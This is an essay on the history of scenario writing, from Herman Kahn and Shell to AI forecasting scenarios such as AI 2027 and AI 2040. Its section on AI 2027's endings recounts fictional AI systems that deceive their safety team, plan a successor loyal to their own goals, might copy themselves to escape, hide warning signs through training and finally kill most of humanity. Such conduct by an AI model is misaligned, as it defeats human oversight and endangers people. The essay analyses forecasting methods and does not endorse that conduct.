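# From Herman Kahn to AI 2027: How Scenario Writing Changed and Whether It Improved

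## What a scenario is, and the works compared

In the study of the future, a scenario is an account of hypothetical events that lead step by step from the present to some later state of the world. In the 1950s the military strategist Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US Air Force, made written scenarios a working tool for thinking through how a nuclear war might start and unfold. In the 1960s Kahn applied the method to technology, economics and politics over the rest of the century. Since 2021 forecasters have used scenarios to describe how artificial intelligence might come to exceed human ability.

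The AI scenarios come with alternative endings, published numerical models, dated predictions and tabletop exercises, which are structured games where people play governments, companies or AI systems and make decisions turn by turn. Kahn's scenarios had these only in part or not at all. It is not obvious whether the additions correct the well-known weaknesses of the older scenarios, and a fair comparison has to start with what each set of authors was trying to do.

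### Scenarios, forecasts, projections and plans

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Kahn and his colleague Anthony J. Wiener defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events". *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) calls this probably the most accepted definition in the field. For Kahn and Wiener, the purpose of a scenario was to direct attention to causal processes and to decision points, where somebody could choose differently. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, Kahn thought a scenario helps to work out how an outcome could come about and which alternatives at each step could advance, stop or divert the process.

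The word "scenario" comes from theatre and film, where it means a plot outline. One story credits the humorist Leo Rosten with suggesting it to Kahn's circle because "screenplay" lacked dignity. But soldiers used the word earlier. In *Political-Military Scenarios*, the RAND analyst DeWeerd (1967) recalled hearing a general ask, in the summer of 1944, for the "scenario" of a recent military event, and thinking the general was joking.

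DeWeerd also describes a scenario that Matthew Ridgway, later a famous general, wrote in 1940 to open a war game. In it, Japan went to war with the United States by a surprise air attack on the Pacific Fleet in Pearl Harbor. Fellow officers objected that this was "so improbable that it did not constitute a proper basis for a maneuver". Japan made such an attack the following year. We can't infer from one remembered success how often scenarios come true, but the example does show what they are for. Even if Ridgway thought the attack unlikely, players who accepted the premise could ask how a fleet in harbour becomes a target, and at what point somebody could move it.

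A forecast makes a stronger claim than a scenario, because the forecaster states what he or she expects to happen, ideally with a date and a probability. If Ridgway had written that there was a one in ten chance of Japan attacking Pearl Harbor before the end of 1941, that would have been a forecast. In a projection, the analyst extends trends under stated assumptions and claims only that the result follows if those assumptions hold. A plan sets out what somebody should do.

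Usage is looser than these definitions. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* lists four features that are more common in scenarios than in other statements about the future: a scenario covers many aspects of the world at once, describes them without full detail, usually belongs to a group, and claims less confidence. Writers tend to use "forecast" and "prediction" for the statements they are surest of, "projection" for less confident ones, and "scenario" for the least confident. Even a scenario has to be likely enough to deserve a busy person's attention. For scenarios that start from a desirable future, the document advises distinguishing the elements included because they seemed likely from those included because they seemed good.

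The difference matters most when people judge the work afterwards. DeWeerd held that one mistake ruins a prediction of a single event, whereas in a well-developed scenario the credibility of the rest makes up for one weak element. That is reasonable for a scenario used to run a war game, but wrong for one that is also a forecast, because a chain of events can never be more probable than its least probable event.

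### Kahn at RAND and the Hudson Institute

Kahn's RAND scenarios described alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), Kahn convinced the Air Force by comparing these paths that different sequences of events could end in very different outcomes, some more desirable than others. The scenarios were hypothetical, and Kahn attached no probabilities to them.

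Scenarios of this sort grew longer as the strategic situation changed. While the United States had clear nuclear superiority, DeWeerd explained, a war game could open with two sentences saying that one side had launched a surprise atomic attack on the other at a given hour. The scenario didn't need to give a reason for the attack or mention allies. Once the Soviet Union could do serious damage in return, analysts had to consider limited wars, for which the writer has to explain what each country wants, what losses it would accept and why it holds back. DeWeerd remembered a game with no opening scenario in which the player for Britain answered a Soviet threat by moving the British army to Colorado.

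His rule for scenarios set in the future was that the writer should account for every difference from the present, with "no great unexplained leaps, no uninvented weapons". He also warned that it was dangerous to write a scenario expressly to make a particular weapon or strategy look good.

In 1961 Kahn co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that soon employed at least eighty people. He kept publishing on nuclear strategy for a while, then moved towards the long-range study of society in the mid-1960s, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016).

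### The Year 2000

Kahn and Wiener wrote the book for the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of thirty people under the sociologist Daniel Bell that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up in October 1965. The members wanted "baselines", a compilation of likely and possible developments from which they could discuss policy, and the job went to Kahn, a fellow member. He and Wiener assembled the book from five years of work at the Hudson Institute. Kahn's biographer later called it the fundamental text of futurology.

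Kahn and Wiener set out their method in an article for *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They began with thirteen long-term trends that they expected to continue, including urbanisation, population growth, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and a growing capacity for mass destruction. They grouped the major events of the century into thirty-three-year blocks to see what had changed from one to the next. Then they extrapolated variables such as population, literacy and national income. They called the result a "surprise-free projection", a future in which current trends and assumptions continue without major upsets. From it they built a baseline future, the "standard world", and then changed some of its features to create alternative worlds, which they called "canonical variations".

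The standard world is specific in places. It has 6.4 billion people, whom Kahn and Wiener sorted by country into income classes from "preindustrial" to "visibly postindustrial". About half of all Americans live in three giant urban belts, one of which, "Boswash", runs from Boston to Washington. Kahn and Wiener also listed one hundred technical innovations they thought likely by the end of the century.

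It is hard to say how much of this is prediction. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, noting that a surprise-free projection could be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have a probability well below one in a hundred. Yet they also wrote that they expected certain trends to continue and certain inventions to arrive. Muehlhauser takes the denial to cover the big-picture worlds but not the concrete claims made along the way, which seems the fairest reading. On that reading, the hundred innovations can be marked right or wrong, while the standard world has to be judged by whether it was useful for thinking about the future.

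### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI scenarios depend on three terms that Kahn's readers would not have known in their present sense. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), the leading company soon has datacentres that can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times as much.

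*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at every intellectual task. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. The idea is a feedback loop in which AI systems help researchers build better systems sooner, and those systems help even more. The AI Futures Project measures this speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without. The project estimates that better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress and more compute for the rest, so a multiplier of 1.5 would speed up overall progress by roughly a quarter. A high multiplier also can't last long. At 100, a year's worth of algorithmic research would take 3.65 days, but the researchers would also reach diminishing returns a hundred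 times sooner.

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Its authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had written a shorter AI scenario in 2021; Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record; Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety and policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 they make its algorithmic research 50% faster. In mid-2026 China, which is short of chips, starts to nationalise its AI research, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal one of OpenBrain's models. In January 2027 a new model triples the pace of research. During 2027 AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks, and the story splits into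 two endings, "race" and "slowdown".

AI 2027 states that "Our goal is predictive accuracy", which is close to the opposite of Kahn and Wiener's disclaimer. Its authors drafted the story one period at a time, then threw the draft away and did it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. But they also called the task impossible, described their forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and thought the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI of general human ability but that their median estimates had been somewhat later, so even this story does not quite match its authors' forecast.

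*AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes slowing the whole field down, followed on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*, 2026). According to the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* (2026), it would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

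Plan A is described in its own text as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Its authors wrote it as a scenario because they think most AI policy proposals fall apart when someone tries to describe in detail a world in which they work, and they wanted to test their own proposal that way. They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do mean the effects that follow its adoption as predictions. According to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), these include an economy that roughly doubles every year and, by the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans in paid work. A reader therefore has to separate the recommendations from the forecasts, much as a reader of *The Year 2000* has to separate the speculation from the forecasts.

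### The weaknesses to test

Six questions come out of the older work, several of them from remarks by the people who did it.

- Does the baseline leave out surprises? Kahn and Wiener left them out on purpose, and conceded that this became harder to defend the further ahead they looked.
- Do the alternative futures stay too close to the baseline? Kahn and Wiener described their own variations as nearly surprise-free.
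- How much arithmetic stands behind the numbers, and can an outsider check it? In Daedalus, Kahn and Wiener called their economic ranking of the world's nations in 2000 "rather impressionistic" and declined to defend the order in detail.
- Are the predictions precise enough to be wrong? Number 66 of the hundred innovations is new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills. It is hard to imagine a world in which that clearly fails.
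- Does detail persuade readers of more than the evidence supports? DeWeerd advised scenario writers to win over their critics with careful detail and internal consistency.
- Who does the writing, and whose knowledge is missing? At one of the Commission's meetings Paul Ylvisaker, a participant, complained that the group was not "terribly rounded" and had nobody young enough in it. *AI 2027* has five authors, and four of them also wrote *AI 2040*.

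## How scenario techniques reached AI forecasters

Today's AI scenarios have two sources. The first is a tradition that passed from Kahn's seminars through the oil company Shell and a Californian consulting firm to policy institutes, and several people in it wrote down what they borrowed. The second began in 2021, when a few AI forecasters started writing future histories and criticising each other's drafts.

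AI forecasters may use the same techniques as earlier scenario writers without having learned from them, because anyone who writes a detailed future runs into the same problems and may find the same solutions. Better evidence of influence would be an author who names the source, a record that the people met, or an unusual feature, such as a name or a diagram, that appears in both groups' work.

### Kahn's seminars and Shell

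By 1963 Kahn's group had a general method for building scenarios. Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) describes a Hudson Institute report for ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which Kahn told analysts to choose themes such as politics or military power, list variables under each, and build them into named "alternative future worlds". An analyst could extend present trends, or start from a desired future and work backward. In another method, which Kahn called "morphological", the analyst started from an environment and looked for actors to fit it. Some AI scenario writers now use that word for a different procedure, in which they combine the possible values of several factors and discard the inconsistent combinations. The shared word is therefore not evidence that their procedure came from Kahn.

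*The Year 2000* became an unexpected bestseller, and companies wanted the method behind it. Nearly a hundred multinationals, including Coca-Cola, General Electric, IBM and Shell, sponsored a study of the "corporate environment" that Hudson began in December 1969. Kahn taught mostly by talking, with two slide projectors and hundreds of charts, at retreats that could last days. One Hudson report warned that its charts might be unintelligible or misleading to anyone who had missed the talk.

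In 1965 Shell began planning with a computer system called Unified Planning Machinery, which projected existing trends six years ahead. That year it also gave Ted Newland, a company veteran, a cubicle in London and told him to think about the future. In 1967 Newland and Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, joined an exercise at the Hudson Institute, where Kahn was leading a study of the world up to the year 2000. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the Shell scenarios, the exercise produced two main futures, a "standard" world of free trade and a "world of internal contradictions" with protectionism and heavy government control.

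Shell kept both worlds and renamed the standard one "Belle Epoque". It has no general shortage of raw materials, and multinational companies dominate world trade by the end of the century. In the other world, governments regulate the oil companies, which decline as the coal companies had before them. Shell's planners attended and undoubtedly took their baseline from Kahn. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) also wrote that he and his French colleagues knew Kahn's approach and were "intrigued by its possibilities for corporate planning".

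Newland and Wack drew on French scenario work as well as Kahn's. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, describe a French school around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel that developed a similar practice at the same time but focused more on what *should* happen. By their account, American scenario work came to emphasise probabilities. Newland and Wack asked only that a scenario be plausible and wanted neither probabilities nor recommendations.

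### What Shell added, and the oil crisis

Wack's first trial concerned the French energy market. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might keep the rules that favoured its national oil companies or liberalise them to satisfy the European Community. Combining these possibilities gave four scenarios. Wack found that they led to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions" and were little help to decision-makers.

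The scenarios Shell prepared for the whole company in 1971 did no better. Wack's team took one, which it called "surprise-free" after Kahn's phrase, almost unchanged from the old planning system. In the others, the oil-producing governments tripled their tax take, the world economy grew at half the expected rate, or coal and nuclear power displaced oil. Shell's managers could not base any decisions on these scenarios.

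Wack separated what was already settled from what was still open. If heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, he explained, there is little doubt that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later. He looked for similarly predictable events in oil. In all the 1971 scenarios, Iran would within about five years be pumping oil faster than the industry found it there. Its reserves would then shrink, giving it good reason to stop expanding production and push for higher prices instead. Kahn and Wiener had started from trends they expected to continue, whereas Wack asked which trends someone would have both the motive and the power to break. This seems to me the largest improvement Shell made.

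In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, prices soared, and Shell's scenarios became famous. *Ghost in a Shell* reports Wack's claim that a set of scenarios from 1972 had allowed Shell to foresee the price rise. The magazine editors' note above Wack's 1985 article said more cautiously that Shell's management had been prepared for the eventuality of the crisis, "if not the timing". The 1971 scenarios fit the editors' account better, because in all four the next big rise in the producers' take came in 1975, when an agreement with the exporters' cartel OPEC was due for renegotiation. Wilkinson and Kupers write that the team had decided by early 1973 that business as usual was implausible.

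The popular claim that Shell foresaw the crisis and profited from it is much weaker. Fosbrook calls it an "urban legend", citing three former Shell insiders, and finds the link to the company's financial success questionable. Much of the legend comes from the business journalist Art Kleiner, who portrayed Wack as a visionary in 1989 and then ghostwrote books for two other Shell planners. Two of the three insiders are Wilkinson and Kupers, whose article in the *Harvard Business Review* is noticeably more favorable to the method. Shell's planners probably did understand why prices would rise before they rose, which is a real achievement. But it is a single case, and people remember it because it succeeded.

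### Global Business Network and the grid

One of the two planners, Peter Schwartz, came to Shell from the Stanford Research Institute, where a group under Willis Harman had adapted Hudson's methods but rejected Kahn's confidence that technology would solve scarcity and inequality. Schwartz ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and later co-founded Global Business Network, a consulting firm that taught scenario planning to large companies. The histories disagree about the other founders. Fosbrook names Jay Ogilvy, a colleague from Stanford, while *Ghost in a Shell* names Wack and another Shell planner, Napier Collyns.

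At the firm, Schwartz promoted a simple technique in which the planner picks two important uncertainties, takes the two extremes of each, and crosses them to get a grid of four scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers say that this technique was never central at Shell, though many people think of it as the Shell method. Wack, Shell's most famous planner, had already tried it in France, found it wanting, and given it up.

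Shell's team began with sets of six or seven scenarios and had cut them to three by the mid-1970s, but managers tended to treat the middle one as the best guess. From 1989, two became the norm.

Wilkinson and Kupers cite an American government report that estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed were based on or derived from Shell's process. Since so many people attach Shell's name to a grid that Shell didn't rely on, the figure may reflect the company's reputation more than its method.

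### Policy institutes

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, drew on older scenario techniques for a set of AI scenarios it built between August 2024 and April 2025, and it listed four sources. It took the idea of tying new capabilities to particular military and geopolitical events from a RAND study of emerging technology. Shell's 2025 energy scenarios showed how to combine a story with quantitative modelling. The Centre also used the Shared Socio-economic Pathways, which pair written accounts of how societies might develop with modelled baselines and are used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The fourth source was Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario.

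The Centre built the set using morphological analysis and borrowed from the Delphi method, which RAND researchers had developed to collect expert opinion over several rounds. It credits Delphi and a recent RAND study as sources, but doesn't list Kahn among them.

The link to earlier scenario work is less clear in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (2024), by Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk. The group recommended scenario planning because neither AI experts nor trained forecasters had predicted AI reliably. It described the four-box grid as a common method and extended it to nine boxes by crossing three dates for the arrival of human-level AI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. The main text does not mention Kahn, Shell or Global Business Network. The procedure is so specific that independent invention is hard to believe, and the grid had probably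 become so common that people used it without crediting its source.

### The vignettes workshop

The work that led to *AI 2027* began elsewhere. In June 2021 Kokotajlo, who then worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the researcher Katja Grace organised a two-day workshop for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) planned for participants to write plausible future histories, or "vignettes", read each other's work, attack the implausible parts, and revise. They might ask, for example, whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point in the story, or why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. The organisers had held a trial day some months earlier, and they credited the idea to John Salvatier.

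Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* for this workshop and posted it in August 2021 on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss forecasting and the risks of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history were true, and continued this way to 2026. This method forces the writer to explain how each year leads to the next, but a mistake about 2022 can make every later year wrong. Kokotajlo admitted that he had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted.

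Kokotajlo's standard was that he knew of no similarly detailed trajectory that was clearly more plausible. A story can meet that standard and still be very unlikely, and Kahn and Wiener took the same position on their surprise-free projection. There is no sign that Kokotajlo got the idea from them, and anyone who thinks about the probability of a long, detailed story will eventually reach it.

According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the post promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year later, and the job limited what he could publish. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, which became *AI 2027*. Alexander rated the 2021 predictions highly, and *AI 2027* lists their apparent success among the things that informed it. The only earlier scenario writers Alexander names are two other recent authors on AI,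 L Rudolf L and Josh C.

### What the authors say they owe

The introduction to *AI 2027* says the scenario draws on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. It compares the difficulty of forecasting AI to that of predicting a third world war, and the value of trying to that of the US military's games about a conflict over Taiwan. *AI 2040* repeats the Taiwan comparison and opens its case for writing a scenario with Dwight Eisenhower's line "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The AI Futures Project also cites intelligence agencies, climate bodies and pandemic-preparedness offices as precedents. It links to the International Energy Agency's roadmap to net zero emissions by 2050 as the climate example and to a tabletop exercise called Clade X as the pandemic example.

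No AI scenario writer is known to have cited Kahn directly, though a citation could easily be in a footnote or an interview.

This is odd, because in form *AI 2027* is closer to Kahn's RAND work than to anything from Shell or Global Business Network. It follows a dated chain of events between two hostile powers, with decision points, and its authors used games to develop it. The games come from the military, as the authors acknowledge. The rules for writing seem to have been reinvented. DeWeerd's ban on unexplained leaps and Kokotajlo's question about the twenty nations serve the same purpose, but nothing shows that the workshop's organisers had read DeWeerd.

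Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had some contact with people who used Shell's methods, as they were among the twenty outside experts whom the Centre for Future Generations consulted. The Centre started collecting comments in September 2024, months before *AI 2027* appeared. But the documented influence was on the Centre, which drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 post and generally took *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own estimates.

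If the AI forecasters mostly worked out their methods for themselves, their additions can't be read as deliberate repairs to Kahn's method, and they may have missed lessons that others had already learned. The endings of *AI 2027* may be an example. The team finished the darker ending first, then wrote a second to show a more hopeful outcome. Shell had also settled on two scenarios, but its planners generally avoided pairing a good future with a bad one, on the grounds that there is "nothing to learn in heaven" and nobody wants to visit hell.

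## From canonical variations to alternative endings

Anyone who writes several futures has to decide what will differ between them and what will stay the same. Kahn and Wiener varied world politics and kept the economy constant. In *AI 2027*, everything is the same until a committee makes one decision. Readers who see only the finished stories can easily miss how much these choices ruled out.

### Eight variations on the standard world

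Kahn and Wiener took the standard world, their baseline, and changed the relations between its countries. In Daedalus they sorted the results into three groups. In the "more integrated" worlds, nations consult each other, control their arms and coordinate their policies. The "more inward-looking" worlds are almost as peaceful and prosperous but have little arms control or coordination. The worlds in "greater disarray" are troubled and violent, though the superpowers have not fought a large war with each other.

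These groups contain eight worlds, the canonical variations:

| Group | Variations |
|---|---|
| More integrated | 1. Oriented to stability or the status quo<br>2. Oriented to development or aid |
| More inward-looking | 3. Communism eroded<br>4. Democratic morale eroded, with some Communist dynamism<br>5. A dynamic Europe or Japan |
| Greater disarray | 6. Communism eroded<br>7. Communism dynamic, with some erosion of democratic morale<br>8. A dynamic Europe or Japan |

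In variations 3 to 8, Kahn and Wiener put each of three conditions (Communism in decline, Communism on the rise while democracies lose heart, and a dynamic Europe or Japan) into an inward-looking world and then into a disorderly one. The two integrated worlds differ instead in whether governments care more about stability or about helping poorer countries develop. They included no integrated world with a dynamic Japan, though nothing obvious makes one less likely than the other two.

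The economy hardly changes from one variation to the next. Kahn and Wiener thought it reasonable to expect an integrated world to grow faster than an inward-looking one, but not inevitable, so they gave the ten major powers roughly the same growth in all eight. In every variation, their range for American output in 2000 runs from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars. The range shows how unsure they were about growth, but they don't explain how a poor inward-looking world would differ from a rich one.

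They also assumed that in all worlds the older nations would see few and minor frontier changes, trade would move freely by sea, and most of these nations would be safe without much military effort of their own. The frontier assumption rules out the breakup of the Soviet Union. Two variations come closest to the events of 1989 to 1991 because they include an eroded Communist movement, but the Soviet state survives in both.

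Kahn and Wiener expected the eight themes to alternate or collide. They wrote that only "a Procrustean theory" could squeeze even the next ten or fifteen years into a single theme.

*The Year 2000* describes much worse futures than these in other chapters. One chapter covers nuclear wars that break out in central Europe, between China and the United States, and between China and the Soviet Union, and describes four kinds of postwar world. Another covers "other twenty-first century nightmares", including a major depression, economic stagnation and new mass movements. The complaint that the alternatives stay too close to the baseline therefore applies only to the canonical set. Still, Kahn and Wiener called worlds "canonical" only if the major economies keep growing and the superpowers avoid a large war.

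They usually described a world first and then sketched how history might lead to it. The sketches for the disarray worlds start from events such as the collapse of NATO or an American withdrawal after too many commitments abroad. Raymond Gastil contributed two longer, pessimistic scenarios, one in which isolation leads to war and another in which "victory" leads to totalitarianism. These are probably the closest in the book to the endings of *AI 2027*.

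### The decision over Agent-4

The two endings of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* share a storyline that runs from mid-2025 to October 2027. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps to build the next. Agent-1 is good at hacking as well as at assisting with research, and Chinese officials consider stealing it. They expect to get only one chance, so they have to choose between stealing it now and waiting for a better model. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection, but the team can't tell whether it would try to.

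In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February. Agent-3 follows in March and writes code better than any human. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which surpasses human researchers at AI research but has goals its makers did not intend. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and that it plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the press, and the government responds to the outcry by putting its own people on a committee that oversees the company. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is worrying but not conclusive, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only about two months behind.

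In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some extra training that makes the warning signs go away. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own goals, and Agent-5 wins the trust of officials. The United States and China fill special zones with robot factories because each fears the other. Eventually the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty and design a joint successor, which supposedly serves both countries. In 2030 this successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

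In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and cuts its copies off from each other so they can no longer coordinate their answers. Researchers then catch it lying and shut it down. OpenBrain goes back to older models, brings in outside safety researchers, and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. The government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals so that the company can keep its lead. The new systems become superintelligent, stay obedient, and reach a settlement with China. Humanity survives, and a handful of people control the world's most powerful AI.

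The AI Futures Project's team wrote the race ending first, without aiming at a particular outcome. They then wrote the hopeful slowdown ending, which starts "from roughly the same premises" and took several rounds. They said in a footnote that it was harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a difficult position. Only the race ending came from asking at each step what would probably happen next, so it would be a mistake to read the two as equally serious predictions.

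Both endings also depend on everything in the trunk. AI research speeds up enormously within a year, China steals a model and stays close behind, and Agent-4, the crucial system, lacks the goals OpenBrain intended. *AI 2027* has no ending without these developments, but the team invited outsiders to write alternative scenarios and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best ones.

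### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations tried to lay out the possibilities before writing any stories. It chose morphological analysis because that method can combine more factors than the usual two-by-two grid.

The Centre began with 25 factors that could change a major decision about policy, investment or research, though its published tables list only 22. It then looked for factors that were largely independent of each other. A global recession dropped out because it would matter mainly by making money for AI scarce, and job losses dropped out because they would mostly follow from what AI systems could do. Nine factors were left. The Centre turned each into a question with a yes or no answer:

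- **Useful agents:** can AI systems reliably carry out common, well-defined office tasks of more than five steps?
- **Automated research:** can they make AI research at least three times faster?
- **Guardrails:** do the safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse?
- **Alignment:** does anyone know how to make AI systems share their developer's goals, even once people can no longer judge their work accurately?
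- **Narrow American lead:** is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- **Front-runner:** is any single developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- **Open weights:** can the public download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP?
- **Arms race:** have the American and Chinese governments both started huge projects to beat each other?
- **Agreement:** have at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed to restrict the most powerful models?

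Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The Centre looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it could rule out wherever they occurred, and it published four. This spared it from going through the 512 sets one at a time.

It excluded an arms race without automated research, on the assumption that governments would not make AI a top security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. It also excluded a clear front-runner combined with a narrow American lead, unless there was an international agreement. Finally, it excluded cases with neither automated research nor a solution to alignment, on the grounds that AI would be too weak there for its goals to matter much.

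The fourth rule is different because it excludes a future that the Centre thought might well happen, in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. The Centre left it out "not because it is unlikely" but because futures with misuse were more relevant to policy. (The code printed beside this rule has the guardrails failing, which would remove the misuse cases and keep the harmless ones, but the written explanation is presumably correct.) Focusing on misuse is a sensible way to prepare officials for trouble. But the resulting set of scenarios can't help anyone decide whether to allow open-weight models, because it includes the harms of a bad outcome and no good outcome to compare them with.

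The four rules allow either answer on useful agents, three of the four combinations of open weights and guardrails, seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, American lead and agreement, and five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and arms race. That leaves 2 × 3 × 7 × 5, or 210, possible sets of answers.

From there, the Centre's staff used judgement to get to about ten, which they had already expected to be the most readers could take in. They grouped similar combinations, asked whether changing one more answer would matter to a policymaker, and merged the cases where it wouldn't. The procedure is less mechanical than the number 512 makes it look, and the Centre conceded that other people might judge plausibility and relevance differently. Its advantage is that an outsider can find the rule about open weights and object to it, whereas nobody can draw up a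 similar list of what *AI 2027* left out.

In July 2025, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presented the result, five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes them as running "from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion". Unlike Kahn and Wiener's worlds, they also differ in their numbers. The largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 a year in Take-off.

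Some of the endings came from outside experts' comments and from events, not from the nine questions. The Centre's first draft of Arms Race ended in open conflict. Outside experts thought the two powers might just as well settle into a long, wary rivalry, so the Centre wrote both endings. It changed an ending of Take-off after the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong open-weight models, which made a world with many developers look more likely.

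The British government also used morphological analysis for a set of scenarios about AI in 2030, which the Centre took as support for choosing the same method. In 2026 the UK Government Office for Science published a set of five scenarios with six uncertainties. Even if each uncertainty had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, so here too most possible futures are not described in any scenario.

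The Centre's nine questions are also a quick way to check how much two stories differ. Most of them have the same answer in both endings of *AI 2027*, which share useful agents, automated research, a narrow American lead and an arms race. The only clear difference is alignment, which the researchers solve in the slowdown ending but not in the race ending. By this measure the endings are similar, even though everyone dies in one of them, and *AI 2027* has no equivalent of Plateau.

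### Five plans for one president

*AI 2040* has more branches, splitting into five plans in 2029, when a newly elected American president has to choose what to do about the race to superintelligence. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo described the plans as a range of options for that president and said there were far too many possible deals with China to fit into one flowchart.

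Eli Lifland compared the plans in a supplement, where he added a stronger version of Plan C, and five of the six authors estimated how likely each was to happen. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, reports their ranges:

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | Agrees with China to slow down, with each side inspecting the other | 3–15% |
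| B, fight China | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the time gained on safety | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | Slows its own companies by law, without sabotage | 8–25% |
| C, burn the lead | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% |
| D, race | Goes at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 25–50% |
| S, shut it all down | Seeks a worldwide halt lasting at least a few years | Counted under "other" |

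The five plans are less separate than they look. In the short stories for B, C and D, the United States first negotiates with China and fails, each time because it won't let China verify American compliance. In Plan B the rivalry then grows from cyberattacks into physical sabotage, until in 2031 the president must either hand control to the AIs or move towards war. In Plan C the leading company reluctantly pauses, its competitors catch up, and the companies persuade the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still beat China. The main difference between Plan A and these three is whether Washington will admit Chinese inspectors.

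Plans C and D don't have full endings of their own. Hamamoto notes that Plan C at a certain point refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and Plan D refers them to the race ending. So the two endings from 2025 are now among a larger set of options, and the team recommends neither.

The authors are more sympathetic to Plan S. They think it might even be better than Plan A, their own proposal, and prefer Plan A mainly because they expect a complete halt to break down within a decade or so. If they had written the alternatives only to make Plan A look good, they would have included a weaker rival instead of Plan S.

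Every plan still assumes that AI will be close to automating its own research by about 2030 and that the United States will choose what to do. A reader who expects progress to stall, or who works for a European government, will find more to use in the Centre's five scenarios.

### Decisions and different worlds

A branch can stand for someone's choice or for a fact about the world that nobody controls. In the same issue of *Daedalus* as Kahn and Wiener's article, Fred Charles Iklé argued that people who want to shape the future need "guiding predictions", which state what would follow from a course of action and from some of its alternatives. The menu in *AI 2040* consists of such predictions. The canonical variations mostly are not guiding predictions, since no government could simply choose a world with a dynamic Japan. They are better for testing a policy than for picking one, and an official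 could use them to ask whether an alliance would hold up in all eight.

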